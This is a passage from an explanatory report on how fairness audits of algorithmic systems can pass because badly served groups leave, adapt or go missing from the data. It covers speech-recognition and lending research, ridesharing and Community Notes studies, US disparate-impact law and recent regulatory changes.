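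Jin and colleagues instead penalise high losses, whichever group has them:

average loss + ρ × Σ p_s × L_s²

L_s is the loss of group s, p_s is its share, and ρ is the strength of the penalty. A second version squares each individual's loss and needs no group labels. A third gives more weight to groups that had high losses in the previous round. Retraining with these methods converges to a single equilibrium if the population reacts weakly enough to the model. A stronger penalty requires a weaker reaction, so an operator can't increase ρ indefinitely and still guarantee convergence.

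For the first version with two groups, the paper also proves that a larger ρ never increases the difference in loss at equilibrium, though it may not reduce it. The proof assumes that the larger group always has the lower loss, and that a larger difference in loss leads to a larger difference in the groups' shares. In the paper's example with the values 1 and 0, a penalty with ρ = 1 delays B's disappearance from the sixth round to the eighth. No value of ρ prevents it, because the best estimate stays closer to A's value while A is larger, so A's share keeps growing. The convergence guarantee does not apply to this example because people react too strongly.

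In simulations with invented data, credit records and handwritten digits, the new methods reduced both the difference in loss and the imbalance in shares. Stronger penalties had larger effects in the simulation with invented data, where the operator retrained 30 times on groups that started at 30% and 70%. But the researchers set a minimum share for each group of 2% in that simulation and 10% in the one with digits. The results therefore suggest that the methods can slow or limit a group's decline, but provide no evidence on whether they can save a group that would otherwise disappear.

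### People who change instead of leaving

A fairness metric can also improve without better treatment when everyone stays but the system's decisions change them. Such changes can undermine a criterion that looks fair at first. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu et al., 2018) describes a lender that satisfies equal opportunity by approving more high-risk applicants from a disadvantaged group. Some of them default, their credit scores drop, and the group may end up worse off than before. *Fairness Is Not Static* (D'Amour et al., 2020) uses simulations to study the long-term effects of fairness constraints.

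This earlier work showed that a decision that satisfies a static criterion can do harm later. More recent work shows that the harm can itself improve the audit result. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, the result improves because groups disappear, while in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026), it improves because people become less likely to repay. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* models a lender that evaluates each applicant twice. After the first decision, an applicant's score rises if they repay a loan and falls if they default. In some versions, it also falls if the lender refuses them. The lender then applies the same thresholds to the new scores.

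Suppose a lender has 100 applicants who each have a 50% chance of repaying. If it refuses them and their chances stay the same, it will be wrong about 50 of them next time, whatever it decides. If instead it approves them, 50 default, and defaulting lowers those people's chance of repaying to 10%, it will refuse those 50 next time and be wrong about only 5 of them. It will still be wrong about 25 of the others, so it makes 30 mistakes instead of 50. Its accuracy is 20 percentage points higher because 20 fewer people are able to repay.

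This could change the result of an audit. If these 100 applicants belong to a group of 1,000 and nothing else changes, the group's accuracy rises by 2 points. An accuracy gap of 6 points would shrink to 4, so a system that failed with a 5-point tolerance would now pass. The group would still have all its members and the same share as before.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the effect on American credit scores, using 500,000 simulated applicants, of whom 88% were white and 12% Black. In their extreme case, repaying never raises a score and defaulting lowers it by 150 points. As they gave more weight to fairness, defined here as reducing the worse-off group's refusal rate, the lender approved more Black applicants who were more likely to default than to repay. After one round, the lender's accuracy had improved and Black applicants' average chance of repaying had fallen. A lender that counted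 only gains and losses on approved loans saw no such improvement, because it gained nothing by correctly refusing people.

Fairness requirements can also benefit both the lender and the worse-off group. Valdrighi and colleagues let repayment raise scores by 75 points and a refusal lower them by 50. Compared with giving fairness little or no weight, a fairer policy left the lender better off, reduced refusals in the worse-off group, or did both, without making either outcome worse. That policy lowered the threshold for Black applicants from about 655 to about 580 and left the threshold for white applicants unchanged.

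Requiring equal refusal rates worked less well, because the lender could also comply by refusing more white applicants. At one fairness weighting, the threshold for white applicants rose from about 600 to 700. The lender's costs were lowest when it gave fairness no weight. All these results cover a single round of changes under rules the researchers chose, so they show what is possible but not how real borrowers respond.

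Measures based on wrongful refusals have a similar weakness, because they count only people who are still qualified. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that if a refusal damages someone's qualifications more than a default would, refusing more people can make such a measure look better.

Suppose an employer accepts 100 of a group's 200 qualified applicants, or 50%. If 40 of those it refused lose their skills while out of work, and the employer makes the same decisions the following year, it accepts 100 of the 160 who are still qualified, or 62.5%. The group now seems better treated by the standard of equal opportunity. An auditor who followed the original 200 only to see who had left would miss the problem, because all of them are still applying. The auditor would also have to record how their qualifications had changed since the first refusal.

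## Do badly served groups leave real systems, and is their leaving a harm?

In the theorems and simulations so far, researchers chose the rule by which people leave. A real audit passes because of suppression only if the system served a group worse, this drove members away, and the auditor then found equality among those who stayed. Researchers have documented unequal service many times, but they have much less evidence that it drives people away, and very little about what an audit found afterwards.

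### Unequal service

The most evidence comes from speech recognition. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review, reports that studies consistently find higher error rates for speakers of African American English. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, describe earlier tests in which systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft got more words wrong for Black speakers than for white speakers. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, report an error rate about twice as high for Black speakers as for white speakers. The main cause is that developers trained the systems mostly on standard American English. Some systems also fail on grammar that was rare in their training data, such as the "be" in "she be working", which means she works regularly.

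Badly served groups don't always leave. Tucker (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion*, cites evidence that algorithms that predict college success are less accurate for racial minorities. But a student can't easily switch to another college's algorithm, and may not know that one exists.

### Do errors make people leave?

Hashimoto and colleagues tested this with autocomplete, which suggests the next word as someone types. They trained simple language models on 366,361 tweets in African American English and Standard American English, using five mixtures that ranged from 10% to 90% African American English. They used two training methods, ordinary and worst-case, on each mixture, which produced ten systems. They then recruited 1,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects with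 the help of one system, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it.

Among people who typed the minority dialect, worst-case training raised the share who said they would continue from 0.7 to 0.85, and median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0. Both measures fell slightly for the other dialect. If these answers were real retention rates and the same number of newcomers arrived each round, worst-case training would double the minority group's eventual size, from 3.3 to 6.7 times its number of newcomers per round.

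But nobody in the experiment left a system. Participants answered one question about a system they had just tried, and the researchers simulated later changes in user numbers from those answers because a live experiment would have cost too much. The researchers also assigned the dialects, so someone who typed tweets in African American English may not speak it. Participants' comments suggested that they valued correct slang more than correct common words, so the loss the models minimised was an imperfect predictor of whether people would stay.

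*Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) reports a live experiment on a job-matching platform that tested recommendations meant to help users who had received few approaches from employers. The odds of leaving were about 4% lower for users with no earlier approaches, 5% lower for those with one or two, and 1.5% higher for those with three or more, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Matching overall did not clearly improve either, so the change may have been too small to show whether better treatment keeps people.

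Between 2023 and 2025, Liang and Wassink surveyed 215 speakers of minority dialects in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson about speech recognition. When asked how they dealt with recognition problems, 49.8% ticked "I just stop using it". The figure ranged from 36% on the Gulf Coast to 80% in Tucson, where most of the 25 participants were Native American.

Liang and Wassink treat these answers as evidence that people abandon the technology completely. The survey doesn't support a reading that strong, because every participant also reported using voice technology regularly. Many may have given up on only one task or device. The survey also had no comparison group of standard English speakers, who lose patience with voice assistants too. The sample could also understate exit through the same survivorship bias that affects an audit of current users, since people who had given up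 voice technology altogether were unlikely to qualify as regular users.

People may also react differently to the same errors. *Unheard in the Digital Age* (2026) summarises research from 2023 in which frequent voice assistant errors lowered self-esteem and opinions of the technology among Black participants but not among white participants. If such reactions affect who stays, two groups with equal accuracy could still have unequal retention.

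### People who adapt instead of leaving

Far more of Liang and Wassink's participants reported adapting than stopping. 83% said they repeated themselves to make the system understand them. The survey offered more detailed options outside Atlanta, and there 73% said they spoke louder and 71% said they slowed down. A participant from the Gulf Coast described putting on "my white voice" for Apple's Siri. In the smaller study by Mengesha and colleagues, 28 of 30 Black users said they changed the way they spoke.

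A system can pass an audit because members of a badly served group have adapted to it, even if none of them have left. Suppose a speech recogniser understands 90% of Group A's commands, and 80% of Group B's when B's members speak normally. If B's members raise their figure to 87% by speaking slowly and avoiding their dialect, an auditor who uses recordings from the system will find a 3-point gap and pass the system at a 5-point tolerance. The recogniser is no better at understanding B's normal speech, and the accuracy figures don't measure the effort B's members make. An auditor who collected new recordings of ordinary conversation would still find the 10-point gap.

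People can also keep using a system but stop using it for the things it does badly. In *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching*, Harrington and colleagues (2022) watched Black older adults ask a Google Home speaker about health. Some participants gave up on a question when they realised the speaker would not understand it, and asked about something else.

When users stay but give up on requests a system handles badly, the effect on an audit is the same as when a group's worst-served members leave. Suppose an assistant understands 95% of a person's everyday requests and 60% of their health questions, and the person asks 50 of each. Its accuracy is 77.5%. If the person stops asking 40 of the health questions, accuracy on the remaining 60 requests is about 89%. The person is still a user, so even a complete count of departures would not show the change.

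For text-based language models, the evidence is mostly indirect. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), on when a chatbot should write in African American English, reviews research on how speakers adapt to language technologies and how frustrated they become. Much of that research concerns speech recognition, where the system must understand the dialect rather than produce it. The research does not show that speakers have left chatbots because of errors.

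### Looking for an audit that passed after people left

Data from the ridesharing platform BlaBlaCar allow an unusually direct test of whether exit explains a shrinking gap. The unequal treatment there came from passengers, who choose among drivers after seeing their names, photographs and reviews. In *Fighting discrimination with reputation*, Lambin and Palikot (2026) collected data on 224,749 drivers in France between 2017 and 2019. They classified drivers as minority if their names or photographs suggested Arabic or African origin.

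Among drivers with at most five reviews, minority drivers earned 11.6% less than similar non-minority drivers. The gap was 8.2% for drivers with 6 to 15 reviews and 3.3% for drivers with more than 15. An auditor who examined only this last group and tolerated gaps of up to 5% could therefore pass the platform. The gap would narrow in this way if the minority drivers whom passengers treated worst had quit early.

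Lambin and Palikot checked whether minority drivers were more likely to leave. When they sorted the data into ten equal groups by number of reviews, the minority share was 16.4% in the lowest group, 13.0% in the sixth and 14.9% in the highest, so it did not fall steadily with experience. In December 2018 they also rechecked drivers' profiles and counted anyone without new reviews as having left. Experienced minority drivers had about 12% lower odds of leaving than other experienced drivers, and new minority drivers were no more likely to leave than other newcomers.

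Survivorship bias is still possible when both groups leave at the same rate. If the lowest-earning minority drivers leave while other drivers leave at random, the gap among those who remain will shrink. Evidence from a 2018 rail strike makes this explanation less likely. The strike brought extra passengers, and therefore extra reviews, to people who happened to drive on strike days. Afterwards, new minority drivers who had worked on those days earned €2.86 more per trip than new minority drivers who hadn't. Among other new drivers, the difference was €1.78. The two gains differed significantly only at the 10% level, but the result supports Lambin and Palikot's explanation that reviews narrowed the gap by correcting passengers' low expectations.

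This case is evidence that poor treatment does not always make people leave. BlaBlaCar drivers make the journey for their own reasons and sell seats to share its cost, so they lose little by staying. Minority drivers also adapted their prices. Lambin and Palikot estimate that, to win passengers and reviews, new minority drivers set prices 7.2% below the level that would have earned them the most at the time, compared with 4.7% for other newcomers.

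A group's share can also fall because its members change sides. In Community Notes, on the social network X, volunteers write notes about misleading posts and rate one another's notes. In September 2022, X began scoring raters by how often they agreed with the system's final verdict on a note, and requiring new contributors to reach a minimum score before they could write notes. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) used rating patterns to place each rater on one of two sides. After the change, the minority side's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%.

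Some of these raters moved towards the centre or crossed over to the majority. Among 1,202 raters active both before and after the change, the correlation between a rater's alignment with a note and the rating they gave it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. An auditor who compared how often each side agreed with the final verdict could find a smaller gap simply because the minority had stopped disagreeing. The minority here is defined by viewpoint, not by race or sex. Other events may also have contributed to the shift, such as Elon Musk's purchase of the company that October. But raters active before the rule changed shifted more than new raters did, which is consistent with Alimohammadi and colleagues' view that the rule encouraged conformity.

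None of these field studies documents a system that passed an audit because a badly served group had left. Doing so would require the audit result, a record of who left, and evidence of why they left, and perhaps only the operator has that record. The mechanism is well established in theory, and field evidence supports parts of it, but how often it occurs in deployed systems is unknown.

### A group may be better off elsewhere

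Even a documented exit might not be a harm. People may have found a better service, lost interest, or moved away. The models in earlier sections had only one system, so anyone who left it disappeared from the analysis.

Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, analyse several services that compete for the same groups. People gradually move towards the service that works best for them, and each service retrains on the users it has. The total loss is

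Σ_i Σ_j β_i × α_ij × R_i(θ_j)

Here β_i is group i's share of the whole population, α_ij is the fraction of that group using service j, and R_i(θ_j) is the group's average loss under that service's model. People reduce the total when they move to a service with a lower loss, and services reduce it when they retrain for their current users, so the total never rises.

Dean and colleagues also prove that in a stable equilibrium each group uses a single service, except where several services are equally good for a group and none could serve it better. Complete separation is therefore the normal result of competition, and a service left with one group passes any comparison between groups because it has no second group to compare.

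The earlier example with one setting, in which a model designed for one group is 90% accurate for that group, shows how different the consequences can be. If B makes up 10% of users, the operator chooses a setting of 0.1, which gives 89.8% accuracy for A and 73.8% for B. Suppose that B's members are as well off without the service as with one that is 75% accurate.

| What B's members do | What they get | Audit of the original service |
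|---|---|---|
| Stay | 73.8% accuracy | Fails, with a 16-point gap |
| Move to a service designed for them | 90% accuracy | Passes |
| Stop using any service | The equivalent of 75% accuracy | Passes |

Dean and colleagues model opting out by adding a "null learner", a service that never changes. B's members are slightly better off opting out than staying, so leaving is a sensible choice, but they would still be much better off with a service that worked for them.

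Competition doesn't guarantee that a small group will get a service that suits it. In an example adapted from Dean and colleagues, three groups make up 45%, 45% and 10% of the population, their best settings are 0, 1 and 5, and loss is the squared distance from the best setting. With two services, average loss is lowest, at 0.225, when one chooses 0.5 and serves both large groups and the other chooses 5 and serves the small group. But the services can also settle at 0 and about 1.73, with the second large group and the small group sharing the latter. The average loss is then about 1.31 and the small group's own loss is about 10.7, yet no group can lower its loss by switching.

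More competition between services usually helps, but not every group benefits. Dean and colleagues simulated 50 groups and repeatedly split one service into two. Total loss fell as services were added, but some groups ended up with a higher loss than before. They also caution that separation may be undesirable where it matters that groups use the same institution. If every group left for its own school, the schools might predict each pupil's needs very accurately, and the result might still be bad.

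### When is leaving a harm?

Whether an exit is harmful depends first on what alternatives people have. If B's members leave a music service for one that recommends music they like better, they lose very little. If every lender uses the same credit score, a borrower who leaves one lender because of an error in that score will face the same error at the next. An alternative also has to be affordable and open to the people who need it.

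The harm of leaving also depends on how important the service is. Someone who gives up on a voice assistant for choosing songs can press a button instead, but someone who stops asking about a symptom may delay treatment. People are less likely to leave a service they badly need, so a group's share of users may fall little even if the service treats them badly. Those who do leave may lose the most. The size of the fall in a group's share is therefore a poor measure of the harm.

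It also matters whether people leave after the system makes mistakes about them. Suppose it misjudges 100 of B's 500 members, and 30 of those 100 leave, compared with 40 of the other 400. If the misjudged members had left at the same 10% rate as the others, only 10 would have gone. Mistakes therefore account for about 20 of the 70 departures, if the two sets of people are otherwise alike. Other reasons for leaving, such as moving to another city or finding a cheaper competitor, would probably affect both sets equally. The comparison can undercount the departures caused by mistakes, though, because people may leave after hearing about mistakes that affected others, as they did in Dankloff and colleagues' simulation.

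An operator can be at fault even if the people it drove away are now better off. If a bank wrongly refuses customers and they find a cheaper loan elsewhere, the refusals were still mistakes. Leaving can also harm people when the operator is not at fault. If a town's only clinic loses patients because a bus route closed, that is serious for them, but it isn't evidence of how the clinic's software treats them.

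"They didn't want it" is the hardest explanation to assess, because what people want depends partly on how they expect to be treated. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* summarises research showing that Black older adults expect trouble with voice assistants, which makes them more reluctant to use them for health information. If a company asked them, they might say they weren't interested. Asking current users would be no better. In a simulated recommender in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), one group falls to 8.9% of users, and in both groups only the people most interested in the content stay.

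### Which population should fairness refer to?

How unequal a lender looks depends on which people are counted. In the earlier lending example, Groups A and B have equal approval rates among the people present. Among everyone who entered, 45% of A and 5% of B are present and approved, so A's rate is 9 times B's. Among everyone eligible, A's rate is 15 times B's.

The present population is the right one for checking whether current customers are treated equally, but it can't show what happened to former customers. The entered population includes former customers and leaves out people who never wanted a loan, so it is a reasonable basis for judging how the lender treated the people it dealt with. But it also leaves out people who didn't apply because they expected a refusal, known in law as discouraged applicants. The eligible population includes discouraged applicants, but it also includes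 people who have no use for a loan.

An MIT Sloan article on Tucker's report recommends comparing the people a system is meant to serve with those who appear in its data and outputs. For an essential service such as health care or basic banking, this suggests using the eligible population as the baseline, since almost everyone needs the service and low use by one group calls for an explanation. For an optional product, the ideal baseline would be everyone who would want it if it worked equally well for them. Auditors can't observe that group directly, so they have to estimate it and defend the estimate. The entered population is a practical starting point, provided auditors also ask who never entered.

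### People on whom a system holds no data

Some people are missing because the system never had enough information to judge them. Tucker calls this "algorithmic exclusion", which she defines as failure or harm that arises from insufficient input data. She compares it to a satellite navigation system in a tunnel, which can't give directions without the car's position, even if its map and software are excellent.

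Her main example is a lender whose fairness audit compares approval rates by race or sex. Applicants without a credit history, formal employment records or a stable address may never reach the stage where the algorithm decides. Because the algorithm makes no prediction about them, it does not misclassify them, and an audit of its predictions leaves them out.

Gaps of this kind often follow existing inequality. American credit files usually include mortgage payments but not rent, so a tenant can pay on time for years without building a record. Tucker reports that Black households occupy 8% of owner-occupied homes and 19% of rented ones. Adding rent to the files would have a cost, since one company charges tenants $5 a month to report their payments. Tucker also notes that nobody knows how much the extra data would improve scores or reduce racial differences in them.

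Statistical methods can estimate a missing item from the rest of a person's record, but some people have no record. Tucker reports that many real systems, including some at companies linked to credit bureaus, return no prediction instead of trying to estimate the missing data.

A system can exclude people even when nobody applies to it or leaves it. When Covid-19 vaccines were scarce early in the pandemic, the American government distributed them with a system called Tiberius, which relied on a 2018 population survey. Tucker argues that such surveys miss some groups more than others, and cites an undercount of 3.3% for Black Americans and 4.5% for Hispanic Americans. If officials send one dose per person counted, a community of 100,000 with a 4.5% undercount receives 4,500 too few doses. The undercount figures come from the 2020 census, not the survey Tiberius used, so they are better evidence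 of the kind of error than of its size.

Exclusion for lack of data differs from suppression because the system may never have treated these people badly, or dealt with them at all. It can also be easier to detect, because when someone applies and the software returns no score, the operator can record the failure and count such cases by group. That count misses people who left earlier and no longer apply. But one problem can lead to the other, since people who leave a lender stop adding to their credit history and may later have too little data for any lender to score them.

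More data is not always the remedy. Albert and Delano (2022) argue in *Algorithmic Exclusion* that whether people should be included in an algorithmic system depends on who benefits from the technology. Tucker likewise limits her proposal to predictions that would improve a person's welfare. She excludes people who deliberately avoid leaving data, and gives the example of a system that American immigration authorities use to find undocumented people, whom a missing record helps protect.

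## How does the law treat people who are missing from the records?

Decades before algorithm audits, American courts had to decide whether to look for discrimination among applicants or in the whole eligible population. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Since 1971, the Supreme Court has read it to cover "disparate impact", in which a neutral requirement excludes a larger share of one group than of another without a good reason. A person who sues over such a requirement needs statistics, and the obvious source is the employer's applicant records. In 1977, the Court decided two cases in which those records left out people who had not applied because they expected to be rejected.

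### People who expected a refusal

In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court considered the case of Dianne Rawlinson, whom Alabama had rejected as a prison guard because she weighed less than 120 pounds. The state also required guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall. According to national figures, the two limits together excluded 41.13% of women and less than 1% of men. The figure for men was slightly too low, since the weight limit alone excluded 2.35% of them, but neither side challenged it and the Court thought the error too small to matter.

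Alabama objected that Rawlinson had no figures for actual applicants. The Court replied that she didn't need them, because qualified people might not apply if they knew they would fail "the very standards challenged as being discriminatory". If everyone below the height and weight limits measured themselves at home and didn't apply, all the remaining applicants would meet the limits and an auditor would calculate an impact ratio of 1. By the Court's figures, 58.87% of women and 99.76% of men in the whole population met the limits, a ratio of 0.59.

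The Court added that Alabama could have produced better data but had not. The state also had no evidence that the limits measured the strength a guard needs, so Rawlinson won on this point. She lost her challenge to a separate rule that kept women out of some jobs in men's prisons.

Rawlinson only had to apply the limits to the population and see who would pass, without finding or counting the women who had stayed away. Anyone can run this test on a published height limit, but few outsiders can run it on a résumé-screening model. People also can't check in advance whether such a model will reject them, so if they give up, it is more likely to be because of past refusals or what they hear from others.

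In *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the government sued a national trucking company for keeping Black and Spanish-surnamed employees in lower-paid jobs, such as local driving, and out of long-distance driving. The Supreme Court held that minority employees who had applied for the long-distance jobs were presumptively entitled to a remedy, and it refused to rule out those who had never applied. It reasoned that if an employer hangs a "Whites Only" sign on the door, its victims include people who read the sign and walk away.

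But each non-applicant had to prove that they would have applied if the company had not discriminated. The Supreme Court called this a "difficult task", and some local drivers may never have wanted long-distance work. The two decisions therefore require different evidence, since population statistics can help show that a requirement excludes a group, but a person who wants compensation must also show why they did not apply. Former customers of the lender that lost nine tenths of Group B would face the same difficulty, even if a court accepted that the lender had driven many of them away.

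### An exception to the four-fifths rule

A year later, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Their four-fifths rule generally decides whether a difference in selection rates counts as evidence of adverse impact. A difference too small to fail that rule may still count if the employer's actions "have discouraged applicants disproportionately" by race, sex or ethnic group. For example, selecting 50% of men and 48% of women could still count as adverse impact if the employer had discouraged women from applying more than men. The Guidelines give no formula for how many missing applicants it would take to override a passing ratio.

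The ratio can also make an employer look worse than it is. Suppose an employer has 100 male and 100 female applicants and selects half of each group. It then advertises widely to women and attracts 100 more, of whom it selects 20. It now selects 70 women instead of 50, but their selection rate has dropped from 50% to 35% and the impact ratio from 1 to 0.7. The Guidelines allow for this too, because a larger difference may not count as adverse impact if special recruiting has made the applicant pool atypical.

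Two other provisions could help with a shrinking group. If there appears to be adverse impact but the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider a longer period, which could include years when the group was larger. The second provision covers employers that have not kept the required records, who could otherwise benefit from having no data. The agencies may infer adverse impact from that failure if the employer has fewer members of the group than would be expected from the relevant labour market.

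### Lenders with too few applications

Redlining is the practice of avoiding certain neighbourhoods when lending, typically those where many residents belong to a racial minority. A lender that redlines may treat everyone who applies equally, so investigators look at where its applications come from and compare the lender with others of similar size in the same market. They can do this because American mortgage lenders must report each application, including those they refuse, with the location of the property.

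In 2023, City National Bank settled with the Justice Department for more than $31 million. The department had alleged that other lenders received more than six times as many applications each year as City National did in the mostly Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods of Los Angeles County.

An invented case shows why refusal rates are not enough.

| | Mostly white neighbourhoods | Mostly minority neighbourhoods |
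|---|---|---|
| Applications to this lender | 950 (95%) | 50 (5%) |
| Refused by this lender | 190 (20%) | 10 (20%) |
| Applications to similar lenders | 4,000 (80%) | 1,000 (20%) |

The lender refuses 20% of applications from both kinds of neighbourhood, so it satisfies demographic parity exactly. But only 50 of its 1,000 applications come from minority neighbourhoods. If it attracted applications in the same proportions as its competitors, 200 would. Chance can't plausibly explain the shortage of 150, which is about 12 times the standard deviation. At the same refusal rate, the missing applications would have produced 120 more loans in those neighbourhoods.

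This comparison partly avoids the problem of defining the eligible population, because people who applied to a competitor clearly wanted a mortgage, and not everyone who lives in a neighbourhood does. But the comparison fails if all the lenders neglect the same places. Suppose minority neighbourhoods would supply 30% of applications if every lender served them well, but each lender gets only 20% of its applications from them. Each lender would then look normal compared with its competitors.

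Investigators also can't tell from a shortage of applications alone what caused it. The lender may have no branches nearby, advertise elsewhere, or specialise in loans that few residents want, so investigators look at its branches, staff and marketing too. In principle, they could find that the lender's earlier refusals had discouraged people, but they can't use a count of applications to distinguish people who stopped applying from people who never applied.

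### What has changed in the United States since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The change that most directly affects people who never apply is in credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination against "any applicant", which, read literally, leaves them out. The Federal Reserve Board responded in 1975 by banning statements that would discourage a reasonable person from applying because of characteristics such as sex. Regulators later extended the ban to race and other characteristics. In 2024, a federal appeals court upheld the ban in a case against Townstone, a Chicago mortgage lender. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had accused Townstone of discouraging Black applicants through remarks on its radio show.

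The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) has since narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants to statements of an intent to discriminate, so a negative impression among consumers is no longer enough to violate it. Encouraging one group to apply does not count as discouraging others. The rule also states that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. Its effective date was 21 July 2026, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026).

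In the invented redlining case, the lender might have caused the whole shortage by advertising only in white neighbourhoods. Under the new rule, that advertising alone would not count as discouragement. A model that drives people away by wrongly refusing them seems not to count either, because its refusals are not statements about whom the lender wants. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued over the rule in May (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The Fair Housing Act also covers home loans, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that this law does allow disparate-impact claims.

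Employment law is changing too. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concludes that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional, though it acknowledges that they were still in effect in June. The office says plaintiffs must prove that a particular practice caused the disparity, and an employer needs only a reasonable business purpose to defend the practice. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) points out that the opinion does not amend Title VII or bind courts.

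The federal government's personnel office removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the Guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescission would remove the passage on discouraged applicants, but it would not overturn *Dothard* or *Teamsters*, which plaintiffs could still cite in court.

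### Rules for auditing algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires yearly audits of hiring tools. It uses employment law's selection-rate ratio but leaves out the exception for discouraged applicants. The auditor normally uses historical data, which are records from one or more employers' use of the tool to assess real candidates. If there is too little historical data for a meaningful audit, the auditor may use test data but must explain their source. For a tool that scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

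All these calculations include only people who applied. The audit in the earlier example found a ratio of 0.979 for women, and it would have found the same ratio if half of the women who might have applied had stayed away. Pooling data from several employers can also hide a change at one of them. If one of ten employers loses all its female applicants, the pooled data will still contain many women from the other nine.

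The provision that lets an auditor leave out categories below 2% makes the problem worse, because it goes by a group's share of the audit data. The EEOC's Uniform Guidelines also use a 2% threshold, but they say an employer should check for adverse impact at least once a year for each group that makes up 2% of the local labour force or of the employer's own relevant workforce. Suppose a group is 10% of the labour force but has fallen to 1.5% of applicants. The New York auditor may leave it out, but the Guidelines still require a check. An employer can reduce a group's share of its applicants by treating the group badly, but it has much less influence over the group's share of the labour force.

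A reader who compared the published summaries from several years could notice that a category was shrinking, because each summary must still give the number of applicants and the selection rate for a category that the auditor left out. The law does not require the auditor to make that comparison or to look for a cause.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) comes closer to covering the whole eligible population. It applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, including many used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. They must train and test these systems on data that is sufficiently representative and has suitable statistical properties for the people on whom they intend the system to be used. They must also check the data for gaps and likely biases, especially where the system's outputs influence its later inputs. A provider that trained a credit model only on its remaining customers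 could therefore fail to meet these requirements, even if the model treated all of those customers equally.

The Act requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs affect future inputs. This duty on feedback loops fits the example in which retraining speeds up Group B's decline, although it is debatable whether a system that its operator retrains from time to time "continues to learn". The 90/80 model also loses Group B, but the duty would not cover it because it does not learn after release.

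After release, providers of both kinds of system must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, but the Act does not expressly require them to count the people who have left. In the 90/80 example, a provider that tracked only overall accuracy would report an improvement as Group B disappeared. A good monitoring plan would include each group's numbers, and a regulator could reasonably ask for them.

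The original timetable applied these duties to hiring and credit systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. Under that later date, providers of these systems would not have to comply yet.

### Should the law count people who did not apply?

If the law counted only applicants, an employer could improve its legal position by discouraging people from applying. An employer with a "Whites Only" sign might have no record of refusing a Black applicant because none had applied. The Federal Reserve Board gave a similar reason for its 1975 rule, saying that discrimination can take place before anyone fills in a form.

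The main objection is that employers and lenders would be held responsible for absences they did not cause. The Office of Legal Counsel relies on *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, a 1989 case about an Alaskan salmon cannery where most cannery workers were nonwhite and most other staff were white. The Supreme Court refused to infer discrimination from those proportions alone, because an imbalance can have many innocent causes. It also worried that employers would adopt racial quotas to avoid lawsuits. Congress reversed another part of the decision in 1991, but plaintiffs must still identify the practice that caused the disparity.

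This is a strong objection to holding an employer liable only because of a shortage of applicants. It is weaker against a case like Rawlinson's. She identified two requirements and showed whom they excluded, so she could probably have met a strict test of causation. The Office of Legal Counsel's lenient standard for business reasons would have been a bigger obstacle, because Alabama could have argued that a heavier guard is plausibly a stronger one, and it might have won.

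The objection is also weaker against an audit that reports missing people without assigning blame. A regulator could treat a shortage as a reason to investigate, much as investigators do in redlining cases. But the Office of Legal Counsel objects even to routine checks for adverse impact, arguing that they bring race into the evaluation of nearly every employment practice.

Defining the eligible pool is also difficult. Women made up 52.75% of Alabama's population aged 14 or over and 36.89% of its labour force, but 12.9% of its prison guards (56 of 435). About 229 of the guards would have been women if their share had matched the population, and about 160 if it had matched the labour force. Neither comparison measures how many women wanted the job.

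Justice Byron White dissented in *Dothard* for this reason. He did not believe that women's share of the people who applied, or wanted to apply, to guard Alabama's prisons was close to their share of the population, and he wanted evidence about the actual pool. He accepted that a plaintiff could show the height and weight limits had distorted that pool, but he thought Rawlinson had not. He was probably right about women's share, but having fewer women in the pool would not by itself change the proportion of them whom the limits excluded. That proportion would be lower if women who want to be guards are taller and heavier than the average woman. But the limits excluded 41% of women and almost no men, so the difference in build would have to be very large to remove the disparity.

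Outside data can narrow the range of plausible pools, but some of that data may soon disappear. Researchers can use employers' annual reports on the race and sex of their workforce to compare an employer with others in the same industry or area. In July 2026, the EEOC voted to propose ending these reports, according to Bricker Graydon's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements* (2026).

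People who applied once and never came back raise fewer of these difficulties. The operator has a record of their applications, so an auditor does not have to guess who wanted the job or the loan. Someone would still have to find out why they left, since a borrower who has bought a house may not need another mortgage. Neither New York's audit rules nor the AI Act expressly requires anyone to count these people.

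## What evidence would reveal a missing group?

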